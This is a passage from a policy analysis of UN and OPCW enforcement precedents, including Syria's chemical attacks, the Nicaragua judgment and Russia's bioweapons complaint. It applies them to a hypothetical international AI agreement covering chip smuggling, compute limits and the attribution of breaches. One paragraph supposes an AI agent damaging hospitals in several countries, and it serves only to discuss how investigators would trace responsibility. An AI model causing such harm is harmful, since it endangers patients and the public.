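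These were breaches of American law, since the Council has never banned chip sales to China, but smugglers could use the same methods to evade a UN ban. An AI panel could have found its first lead in public records, because an estate agency has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips. If the seller cooperated, the panel could have obtained the invoices and serial numbers. American customs records would have shown the chips leaving for Southeast Asia. The panel would have needed help from Malaysia or Thailand to follow them further, and from a government with access to the bank records to trace the payments. The prosecutors could demand evidence that the panel could only request. If it received no further replies, the panel could have reported that 400 chips had left Florida for a buyer who could not account for them. Like the evidence on the Angara, this would have been strong grounds for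 suspicion but not proof of the final step.

Even complete proof of delivery would not show that anyone had trained a prohibited model. Suppose the agreement banned training runs above 10^25 operations, the amount at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. Together, the 400 chips would perform about 5 × 10^16 operations per second and take more than six years to reach the limit. The shipments would breach a chip ban, but one such case would be almost no evidence of a forbidden training run. The panel would have to find many such cases and show that the chips ended up in the same place, or at least with the same developer.

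Electricity use helps reveal only large sites. The 400 chips are rated at up to 400 watts each, or 160 kilowatts in total, which would be easy to miss among the other users of a city's grid. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, would draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Its power lines and cooling plant would be visible from above. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could pass the limit in about three days, but an analyst without access to the site could not reliably tell whether they were being used for that or to answer questions from millions of users.

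Rented computing power is harder to trace because no chip crosses a border. A developer in the banned country could set up a company elsewhere and rent chips there. The cloud provider would know who paid and how many chips the customer used, and thousands of chips working on one job for weeks would suggest training. The panel would learn this only if the provider told it. The Council could close part of this gap by requiring states to make cloud providers check who their large customers are, keep the records, and hand them over on request. The North Korean panel never had such power over private companies, and governments would probably resist it because the records would also reveal much about lawful customers.

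The panel could establish without entering a data centre that a state had obtained banned chips, and roughly how much computing it could do with them. That evidence would be enough to name a smuggler or justify a demand for inspection, but it would seldom prove that the state had broken the limit on training, which is a question for the AI agency's inspectors.

The Council would also have to protect the panel from the Council's own members. Ideally, the panel's reports would become public on a fixed date, and governments could add comments but not delay publication. Experts who disagreed with a finding would write a dissent instead of blocking it, so the panel could include Chinese and American members without giving either a veto over the text. If the panel ever lost its mandate, its files would pass immediately to the AI agency. The team that replaced the panel on North Korea published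 its first report thirteen months after the panel closed, and a developer could buy chips, train a model and put it to use in less time.

If the permanent members refuse to create a panel on those terms, a group like the MSMT would be better placed to monitor chips than the MSMT is to monitor North Korea. Its members could include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply many of the most advanced chips and much of the equipment needed to make them, so it could start from those companies' own records. It would be unable to track chips once that required China's cooperation, and China would have little reason to accept accusations from a group of its competitors.

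## Syria: chemical weapons, Russian vetoes and the transfer of attribution to the OPCW

Between 2015 and 2017, investigators working for the Security Council concluded that Syria's government had carried out four chemical attacks and that the armed group Islamic State had carried out two. Russia, which was fighting on the government's side, vetoed sanctions against Syria and then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In 2018, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to have its staff name the perpetrators instead. Russia could not stop this work because no state has a veto in the OPCW, but Syria refused to cooperate until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

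### From the OPCW to the Security Council

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its 193 members must declare and destroy any they have. The members meet in a Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 states. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General carries out inspections.

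A breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reach the Security Council in two ways. Under Article VIII, paragraph 36, the Executive Council first asks the state to correct the breach by a deadline. If that fails, it can take the matter to the Conference, and in cases of "particular gravity and urgency" it must go directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Under Article XII, paragraph 4, the Conference must also bring cases of particular gravity to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Both provisions use the word "shall", but the Executive Council and the Conference judge for themselves how grave a case is, so they have much the same discretion as the IAEA's Board.

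Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can itself restrict or suspend the rights of a state that ignores the Executive Council's request, and it can recommend collective measures to the members. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it decides questions of substance by two-thirds of the votes cast, while the Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members.

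*The Compliance Provisions*, a legal analysis, says that the Convention does not directly state who determines that a member has broken it, but that the OPCW's bodies have enough latitude to do so. The members later relied on that latitude to take over the work that Russia had blocked in the Security Council.

### The promise in resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who had used them. The United States threatened air strikes, but in September it agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

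The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously on 27 September in resolution 2118, its first on Syria in 17 months. The resolution required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and let inspectors go to any site and speak to anyone. The Council also determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatened international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Security Council requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013). That settled the Article 39 question of whether there was a threat to the peace before any further attack. The Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, as quoted in Al Arabiya's *U.N. Resolution orders destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013).

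The United States and Russia, which had negotiated the text, disagreed about this clause as soon as they had voted for it. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the Council "will impose measures" in the event of non-compliance. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion. He said that the Council would investigate any violation and stand ready to act, but that the violation would have to be proved "100 per cent".

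Lavrov was right about the procedure. The clause did not list any measures, set a deadline or say who would establish a breach. Governments need to know whose assets to freeze, so the Council would have to adopt a second resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Breaking its promise would be politically awkward for the Council, but members remained free to vote against measures. Two years later, the drafters of the snapback clause for Iran solved this problem by specifying the sanctions in advance and having them return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

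Disarmament at first went better than enforcement. By 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. But Syria had not declared everything, and that same year reports emerged of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. The Convention lets states keep chlorine for its many lawful uses but bans its use as a weapon. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed several of these attacks but, like the UN inspectors of 2013, it could establish only that an attack had happened, not who was responsible.

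### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In resolution 2235 of August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for attribution, which means identifying who was responsible for a breach. The mechanism took cases in which the OPCW's mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and had to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments involved. The OPCW lent it staff, but the mechanism was separate from the organisation's own missions, as the International Peace Institute (2017) points out. Its mandate came from the Council and ran for one year at a time.

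A three-member panel led the investigators. They interviewed witnesses, studied satellite images, videos, medical records and flight information, and commissioned work from laboratories and independent experts. They graded evidence as sufficient (credible and reliable), substantial or overwhelming, and named a perpetrator only if the evidence was at least sufficient.

In 2016, the mechanism reported on nine attacks. It attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian armed forces, one on Talmenes in April 2014 and two on Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. Witnesses had described helicopters, and the investigators found no evidence that any rebel group was flying them. They attributed a mustard gas attack on Marea in August 2015 to Islamic State, the only party they judged to have the means and motive. They did not name anyone in the other five cases, which is some evidence against the charge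 that they had decided on the culprit beforehand.

In October 2017, the mechanism attributed two more attacks. It found Islamic State responsible for using mustard gas at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and the Syrian government responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed dozens of people.

### Five vetoes in 2017

The first reports gave the Council the investigation Lavrov had asked for in 2013, carried out by a body that Russia had voted to create. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then proposed the promised Chapter VII measures. Russia vetoed them and cast four more vetoes on Syria's chemical weapons by the end of that year.

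| Date in 2017 | What the draft would have done | For, against, abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Imposed sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations and banned helicopter sales to Syria | 9, 3, 3 | Russia, China |
| 12 April | Condemned the Khan Shaykhun attack and required Syria to hand over flight records | 10, 2, 3 | Russia |
| 24 October | Extended the mechanism for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
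| 16 November | Extended the mechanism for a year, on revised terms | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
| 17 November | Extended the mechanism for 30 days to allow more talks | 12, 2, 1 | Russia |

All five drafts would have passed without the vetoes. Bolivia, then an elected member, also voted against each of them. China joined Russia's veto only in February, saying that the investigations were still under way and that sanctions would disturb peace talks.

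The February veto protected the Syrian government from punishment, and the last three vetoes ended the search for further evidence against it. In October, Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate, saying that the Council should first wait for the Khan Shaykhun report, due two days later. The report blamed Syria, and Russia vetoed the extension again. The mechanism closed in November 2017. Russia used the same weakness in 2024 to end the expert panel on North Korea, whose mandate also needed renewal every year.

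### The argument over Khan Shaykhun

Russia justified the November vetoes by attacking the quality of the investigation. Some of its criticisms were reasonable.

The investigators never visited Khan Shaykhun. They went to the Shayrat air base, from which the United States said the Syrian aircraft had taken off, but collected no samples there. Their panel said that visiting the town was too dangerous, that people had since disturbed the crater, and that it already had enough evidence. These were sensible reasons not to visit the town, but they are less satisfying as reasons not to take samples at the air base, where the government could guarantee the investigators' safety. A positive sample from the base could have been powerful evidence, although a negative one would have proved little so many months later.

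Russia also complained that people in rebel territory had collected much of the evidence, so nobody could rule out tampering. The investigators relied on chemistry to answer this. In 2014, the OPCW had taken samples of the chemicals Syria had declared, including a precursor of sarin. Laboratories compared these with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun and found impurities that pointed to the same production process. The investigators concluded that the sarin was most likely made with precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. To stage the attack, rebels would have needed a large amount of sarin made by the government's method.

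Russia also argued that an explosion on the ground could have made the crater, and that flight data put the Syrian aircraft at least five kilometres from the town. Experts consulted by the mechanism found that the crater's shape fitted a bomb falling at high speed. A weapons expert said that a pilot could have hit the town from that distance, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path.

Russia's best point came from the mechanism's own report. Hospital records showed at least 57 patients had arrived before the attack. The investigators said this could indicate staging or poor record-keeping in chaotic conditions. They did not investigate further because they did not think the discrepancy outweighed the other evidence. They may well have been right, but they should have looked into the discrepancy.

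These flaws could justify more work on the case, but they do not explain why Russia ended the body that could have done that work, or why it refused even a 30-day extension. Russia did propose its own draft on 16 November, which would have extended the mechanism and made it reopen the case. The draft got four votes in favour, seven against and four abstentions. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, Russia vetoed an American draft for a new mechanism. Russia's rival draft would have left the final judgement on responsibility to the Security Council, where Russia could have vetoed a finding of fact as well as a penalty.

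### How the OPCW gained the power of attribution

The United Kingdom took the problem to the OPCW in The Hague, where Russia had one vote among 193. Britain had its own reason to want a stronger OPCW, because a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 had poisoned a former Russian spy. Britain and ten other governments asked for a special session of the Conference, which met that June. Thirty countries supported the British draft decision. The members rejected five proposed amendments, according to the Swedish institute SIPRI, and then adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

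The draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast (al-bab, *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote*, 2018) and got 77 percent. But the 82 governments that voted for it were well under half of the OPCW's members, so Russia and its allies could describe the new power as a minority project. They had even less support for removing it. In November 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 30 against a Russian-backed draft to curb the power (The Moscow Times, 2018). Russia and its allies also challenged the OPCW's budget, which the members usually adopt by consensus.

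Russia objected that the Convention gives the OPCW technical tasks, while only the Security Council can assign blame. The Conference's decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), acknowledges the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace and security, but cites the Conference's duty under Article VIII to oversee the Convention, promote its purpose and review compliance. The Conference's argument seems better, because naming a perpetrator does not order any government to act, and the members can hardly review compliance if they may not ask who broke the rules. Still, the Convention does not mention an attribution team, and Russia could fairly say that it had never agreed to one.

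The decision instructed the Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It covered cases where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the old mechanism had not issued a report. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. The team had no mandate to reopen the Khan Shaykhun case, but Russia could no longer end such investigations with a veto.

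### What the team found

The team has published five reports.

| Report | Attack | Perpetrator named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: mustard gas | Islamic State |
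| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016: chlorine | Syrian air force |

In the second attack on Ltamenah, on 25 March 2017, a chlorine cylinder broke through the hospital roof and affected at least 30 people, according to a passage of the first report reproduced by al-bab (2020). The Douma attack was the deadliest in the table. A helicopter dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings and killed 43 people whom the team identified by name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* quotes Fernando Arias, then OPCW Director-General, as saying that the world now knew the facts and it was "up to the international community to take action".

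The fifth report, on the attack on Kafr Zeita, shows how the OPCW investigates such a case. The OPCW (2026) reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and considered data from 13 samples. It had held the remains of the chlorine cylinder at its own premises since April 2017. Laboratories studied the cylinder's internal corrosion, paint and brass valve, partly to test whether someone could have staged the scene. The OPCW's team also hired experts who had not worked on the case before. The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder near a hospital in a cave, injuring 35 people whom the team could name.

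"Reasonable grounds" is a common standard for international inquiries, but well short of the certainty that Lavrov demanded in 2013. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding of non-compliance. It sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and shares information with the General Assembly's evidence-gathering body for Syria. It cannot compel governments or witnesses to provide information. The Assad government never cooperated, and the team found nothing concrete to support the government's version of events.

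### The suspension of Syria's voting rights

In July 2020, three months after the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions used for the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. According to HSToday, the Council had reasoned that if the air force used sarin in 2017, Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole stockpile.

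The Conference responded in April 2021 by suspending Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, and Asharq Al-Awsat lists Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. The Trench, a site on chemical and biological disarmament, reports that members had never before invoked Article XII in the Convention's 24 years. Syria could still attend meetings, and all its obligations remained.

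This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, and there is no sign that it changed the Assad government's conduct. The Conference could recommend stronger measures but not impose them. The OPCW's Director-General sent the Security Council monthly reports on Syria, but the Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had promised in 2013.

### After Assad

The new Syrian government opened the country to the OPCW. The attribution team's fifth report was the first for which it had full access to Syria, more than nine years after the attack it investigated. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had hidden. Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, according to AP (2026), but the OPCW suspects that there were about 100 more. These discoveries strongly support the Executive Council's 2020 inference that Syria had kept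 part of its arsenal, though they do not prove who carried out any particular attack.

On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, before Syria had met the conditions for restoration. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, writes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the Secretariat were still open in late June. The Conference had made early restoration possible in November 2025 by letting the Council decide in light of "any progress made". The Conference's decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it sets no precedent.

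The early restoration was reasonable, since a government handing over its predecessor's weapons should be treated differently from one that hides them. It also shows an advantage of penalties imposed outside the Security Council. The members could relax the conditions by vote when circumstances changed, while a single permanent member can keep Council sanctions in place by vetoing their removal.

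The work is far from finished. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that in November a Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a timetable to complete the inspections and end the remaining exceptional measures. Lack of money may be the most immediate obstacle. In October, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the OPCW might have to cut core activities, including deployments to Syria, because members were paying their dues late. Homeland Security News Wire singles out the United States for late payment.

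### The reactor at Dair Alzour

An earlier referral of Syria, over a suspected nuclear reactor, had produced no result. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Syria said the building was a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared the ruins and put up a new one. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused to let them return.

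In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June, its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The Council heard a closed briefing from the agency in July and took no action. Russia and China questioned why the Council should deal with a building that no longer existed, and no member brought a resolution to a vote.

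Their argument about urgency had some merit, because a destroyed reactor could not produce plutonium. But the inspectors also wanted to know where Syria had got the reactor and its fuel, and whether related sites survived. The referral gave them no new way to find out. The reactor case never reached the stage where Russia needed to cast a veto, as it did to defeat the draft resolutions on chemical weapons.

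### Attribution in an AI agreement

Negotiators of an AI agreement could give the AI agency a permanent duty to establish who was responsible for a breach and to publish its findings. A Security Council veto could not end this power, because the treaty would create it. The OPCW acquired its power to attribute responsibility only 21 years after the Convention came into force, in a divisive vote, and its standing mandate covers only Syria. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, the United Kingdom asked OPCW members to support independent identification of those responsible for using riot control agents in Ukraine, for which it blames Russia. An AI agreement that covered every member from the start would not need a new majority for each accused state.

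The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. Both belong to the OPCW, where two-thirds of the votes cast can override them, so they have accepted an important treaty without a veto. But they joined before anyone had proposed an attribution team, and China later voted against suspending Syria. A clear attribution clause could lead some states to stay out of an AI agreement. It would still be worth pursuing, because negotiators may never get another chance to add it.

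The agency would also face the problem of proof that divided the Council over Khan Shaykhun. Suppose that an AI agent damages hospitals in several countries and investigators recover its model weights. They might match the weights to a known company's model, much as chemists matched the sarin to Syria's stockpile. That would establish where the model came from, but a thief could have been running it. The accused government could claim, as Syria did, that its enemies had staged the incident. Investigators would need access records and computer logs to answer that claim, and the government might control both.

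The power to attribute attacks does not get inspectors into a country that refuses them entry. The OPCW's team needed three years from the Ltamenah attacks to its first report, and Syria let the team in only after a war had removed the government. The cylinder from Kafr Zeita was still useful after nine years because the OPCW had stored it itself. An AI agency should therefore collect evidence before any dispute begins, for instance by regularly copying training logs and chip records and storing the copies outside the country.

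The agency could also impose stronger penalties than the loss of a vote. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could attract members by sharing safe and responsible applications of the technology, as the OPCW does with support for peaceful chemistry. The agency could then withdraw that benefit from a state that broke the rules or refused inspection. This might work on a country that relied on foreign models and chips. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which would probably be supplying the benefits. Either country could also put pressure on the agency by paying its dues late.

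## When the accused is a permanent member: Nicaragua against the United States and Russia's biological weapons complaint

In 1986, the United States twice vetoed drafts that called on it to obey a judgment in Nicaragua's favor by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. In 2022, Russia complained to the Security Council that the United States and Ukraine had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia had only its own dossier to support the complaint, and its draft resolution got two votes. These are the nearest precedents for a complaint against the United States or China over AI, because the accused government could veto any measure against itself, as Russia did in February 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

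### The judgment of June 1986

In the early 1980s, the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984.

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Nicaragua had made a general declaration of acceptance in 1929, and the United States had made one in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that its declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. It also argued that Nicaragua had never completed the formalities needed to make its own declaration binding. In November 1984, the Court rejected both arguments because the United States had promised six months' notice of any change, and Nicaragua's declaration had appeared as valid on official lists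 for decades. Five of the sixteen judges disagreed about the declarations, but only two denied that a friendship treaty of 1956 also gave the Court jurisdiction.

The United States then stopped taking part. The Court continued without it, and on 27 June 1986 it found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It decided by twelve votes to three that the United States must stop these acts and pay reparations.

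The Court did not accept all of Nicaragua's claims. It found that the United States had encouraged abuses by giving the Contras a manual on guerrilla warfare, but was not responsible for the abuses themselves. The judges also voted eleven to four to apply an American reservation that excluded many disputes under multilateral treaties, according to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. They therefore judged the case mainly by customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty. The United States had said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. The Court found that arms had passed through Nicaragua until early 1981, but held that supplying arms to rebels is not an "armed attack" that justifies force in self-defence.

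### Two vetoes over a request to comply

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not, the other party can turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures. The article does not mention a threat to the peace, so the Council can arguably enforce a judgment without the determination that Article 39 requires.

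Nicaragua brought the judgment to the Council in July 1986, and its president, Daniel Ortega, came to New York to speak. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1986) records eleven votes for a draft urging full compliance. The United States voted against it, and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. Thailand's ambassador said he had no instructions because his country had not yet formed a government after its elections.

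In October, Nicaragua tried again, this time expressly under Article 94. *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (Astorga, 1986) requested an emergency meeting on American non-compliance. The next day, President Ronald Reagan signed a law authorising more aid to the Contras. India's ambassador told the Council that Nicaragua was perhaps the first government to use Article 94 to seek compliance with a judgment.

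On 28 October the Council voted on a mild draft, listed under its sponsors' names as *Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and United Arab Emirates* (1986). It called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed, but included no sanctions, deadline or sum of money. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* records the same result for both votes, eleven to one with three abstentions. The United States voted on its own case, although Article 27 obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from some decisions.

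Vernon Walters, the American ambassador, argued that the ICJ's jurisdiction comes only from a state's consent, which the United States had not given. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1986), he pointed out that eleven of the other fourteen members did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction either. But under its Statute, the Court settles disputes over its own jurisdiction, and the sponsors had cited this rule in their draft. Walters replied that no court can assert jurisdiction without a basis for it. If that reply were enough to escape a judgment, any losing state could use it.

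He also complained that both drafts ignored Nicaragua's own conduct, including its support for rebels in neighbouring countries. This persuaded the British, who did not challenge the October draft on legal grounds but said that Nicaragua had largely brought its trouble on itself. France disliked the drafts' references to the judgment. Thailand, which abstained again, raised a more general problem, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986). Before the Council can act under Article 94, it must first decide whether a state has failed to carry out the judgment, so a political body has to answer a legal question. An AI agreement could avoid this difficulty by having the AI agency certify whether a state it has found in breach has since complied.

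### What became of the claim

On 3 November 1986, the General Assembly called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Only El Salvador and Israel voted with the United States against the resolution. The Assembly could not make the United States comply, and American aid to the Contras continued. Congress ended military aid in early 1988. By then, the Iran-Contra scandal had exposed secret arms sales whose profits had gone to the Contras, and the Central American presidents had produced a peace plan. The judgment probably had at most a minor influence on Congress's decision.

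The Court never fixed the amount of the reparations. In 1990, the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whose government needed American aid and came under American pressure to drop the claim. Nicaragua dropped it in 1991 and the Court closed the case, so the United States paid nothing under the judgment. Still, the United States had wanted Nicaragua to withdraw a claim it had always called baseless, which suggests that the judgment had some bargaining value for Nicaragua.

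The evidence suggests that the judgment did not produce the eleven votes. In April 1984, before the Court had decided anything, thirteen members had voted for a draft on the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, which the United States also vetoed. The mining was difficult to deny and even more difficult to defend. A government with well-established facts can apparently win a large majority without a court, and a judgment can even lose it votes if some members dislike the court's reasoning, as France did.

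### Complaining under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Article V requires its parties to consult each other about problems, and Article VI lets any party that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. The parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but they have never agreed on how the Council should conduct one.

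A nuclear case normally follows an inspectors' report, but a single government can make a complaint under Article VI on evidence that no independent body has examined. No government made an Article VI complaint for 47 years.

In March 2022, ten days after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it had found evidence of American-funded military biological programmes there. In September, at Russia's request, the parties held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva under Article V. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes the four matters on which Russia concentrated:

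- a patent issued in the United States for something that Russia said could be used in biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that, according to Russia, had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- money for Ukraine from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon

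The American funding was real and public. The United States and Ukraine said it paid for work on health security, and both gave technical presentations to rebut the other claims. None of the four points was direct evidence of a weapon. A patent does not show that anyone built the device, and laboratories keep dangerous microbes for many lawful reasons.

Of the 89 parties that attended, the United States, Ukraine and 42 others rejected the allegations. Eight, including China, supported Russia's right to ask questions, but only Russia claimed that anyone had broken the Convention. The meeting reached no conclusion because decisions required consensus and both the accuser and the accused took part. The only earlier meeting of this kind, held in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects over the island, also reached no conclusion.

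UN disarmament officials repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia replied that the officials relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022). Russia described the UN's position fairly, but the UN's inability to check the declarations was not evidence that the laboratories made weapons. Neutral observers also could not check how Russia had obtained the material in its dossier, because Russia had gathered it from laboratories in territory that its army had seized.

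### Two votes in favour

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022. Lederer (2022) reports that the document ran to 310 pages, but it contained the same evidence Russia had presented in Geneva. Russia attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which would investigate and report by 30 November. This investigation would have been the first under the Convention with a Council mandate, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) notes. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would collect evidence or whether it would visit any laboratories.

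On 2 November, China and Russia voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises the members' reasons. Ireland and Albania said Russia had no credible evidence. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation. Mexico thought it unrealistic to expect a commission to form and report within 28 days. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent. Norway found it "deeply problematic" that the state making the complaint had also drafted the resolution. China said that Russia's questions deserved answers and that a fair investigation could provide them, but it did not endorse the accusation.

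The draft was seven votes short, so the three votes against it were not vetoes. Arms Control Law argues instead that the Council must have treated the matter as procedural, because the president announced that the draft had failed for want of votes and did not mention a permanent member's negative vote. But a president would make the same announcement if a substantive draft received only two votes. Security Council Report assumed before the meeting that a veto was possible, which fits the founding governments' 1945 statement that ordering an investigation is a substantive decision. If seven more members had voted in favour, the United States could have vetoed the inquiry into its own conduct.

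The abstentions reflect more than members' views of the evidence. Russia was waging a war of aggression against Ukraine, one of the countries it accused, and would have struggled to win votes for almost any draft about that country. But several members that had avoided taking sides over the allegations, such as Brazil and India, also declined to support the inquiry. Both called for a binding protocol with proper verification.

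The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had nearly finished negotiating an inspection protocol in 2001, when the United States rejected it. The American government argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. As a result, the United States had no inspectors' reports to use in answering Russia's complaint in 2022.

### Complaints as propaganda

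Russia lost the vote, but it had made its accusation at three Council meetings by May, and its October complaint led to two more. Filing a complaint takes little effort and obliges the accused to reply in public. Much of the audience for the accusation is outside the Council. Lederer recalls an Associated Press investigation which found that the claim about secret laboratories was uniting COVID-19 conspiracy theorists and QAnon followers online. Russia also used its defeat to blame Western delegations, which its deputy ambassador said had virtually sabotaged the negotiations, according to the state news agency TASS.

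Russia's diplomats may have cared more about making the accusation than about having it investigated, though nobody can prove what they privately believed. They reportedly ignored other members' suggestions for a clearer mandate, and the deadline they set left almost no time for a real inquiry. Lentzos points out that nothing prevents Russia from filing further complaints.

China and the United States could each easily assemble a similar complaint about AI against the other. China, for example, could accuse the United States of a secret training run above the agreed limit, citing an AI company's defence contract, a patent for a cyberattack technique and satellite images of a new data centre. All three could be genuine without showing that the run took place. To disprove the charge, the United States might have to reveal training logs and customer details to a rival, and if it refused, China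 could present the refusal as an admission.

Requiring the AI agency to make a finding first, as with the snapback clause, would reduce this risk too. To prevent delay, the agency would have perhaps 30 days to examine the evidence and publish its findings. If it missed the deadline, or if the accused refused to admit inspectors, the complainant could go to the Council directly.

Arms Control Law suggests another safeguard, barring complaints that rely on evidence another consultative body has already found inconclusive. This would work badly with a body that decides by consensus, because the accused could make any evidence inconclusive by disagreeing with it. The rule would be reasonable if it applied only to evidence that independent inspectors had examined.

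### What a finding is worth without a measure

A finding that the United States or China had broken the limit would matter even if a veto blocked every measure. It would matter most to the other leading AI state, which would have to decide whether to keep its own promises. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend a treaty. With a published technical finding, they could suspend the part that had been broken, and third countries could judge whether the response was proportionate. Without one, each government would rely on its own intelligence, and a government could use a false accusation as an excuse to start racing.

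Other governments could act on the finding too, as some appear to have done with the monitoring team's reports on North Korea. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The agency could also clear an innocent government, which the UN's disarmament officials could not do for Ukraine and the United States in 2022.

The Nicaragua case suggests two clauses that would protect such findings. The treaty should give the agency itself the power to settle challenges to its authority. It should also keep a state that withdraws answerable for earlier breaches, so that no state can escape a complaint by changing its commitments three days beforehand.

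## The General Assembly when the Council is blocked: Korea, Suez and Ukraine

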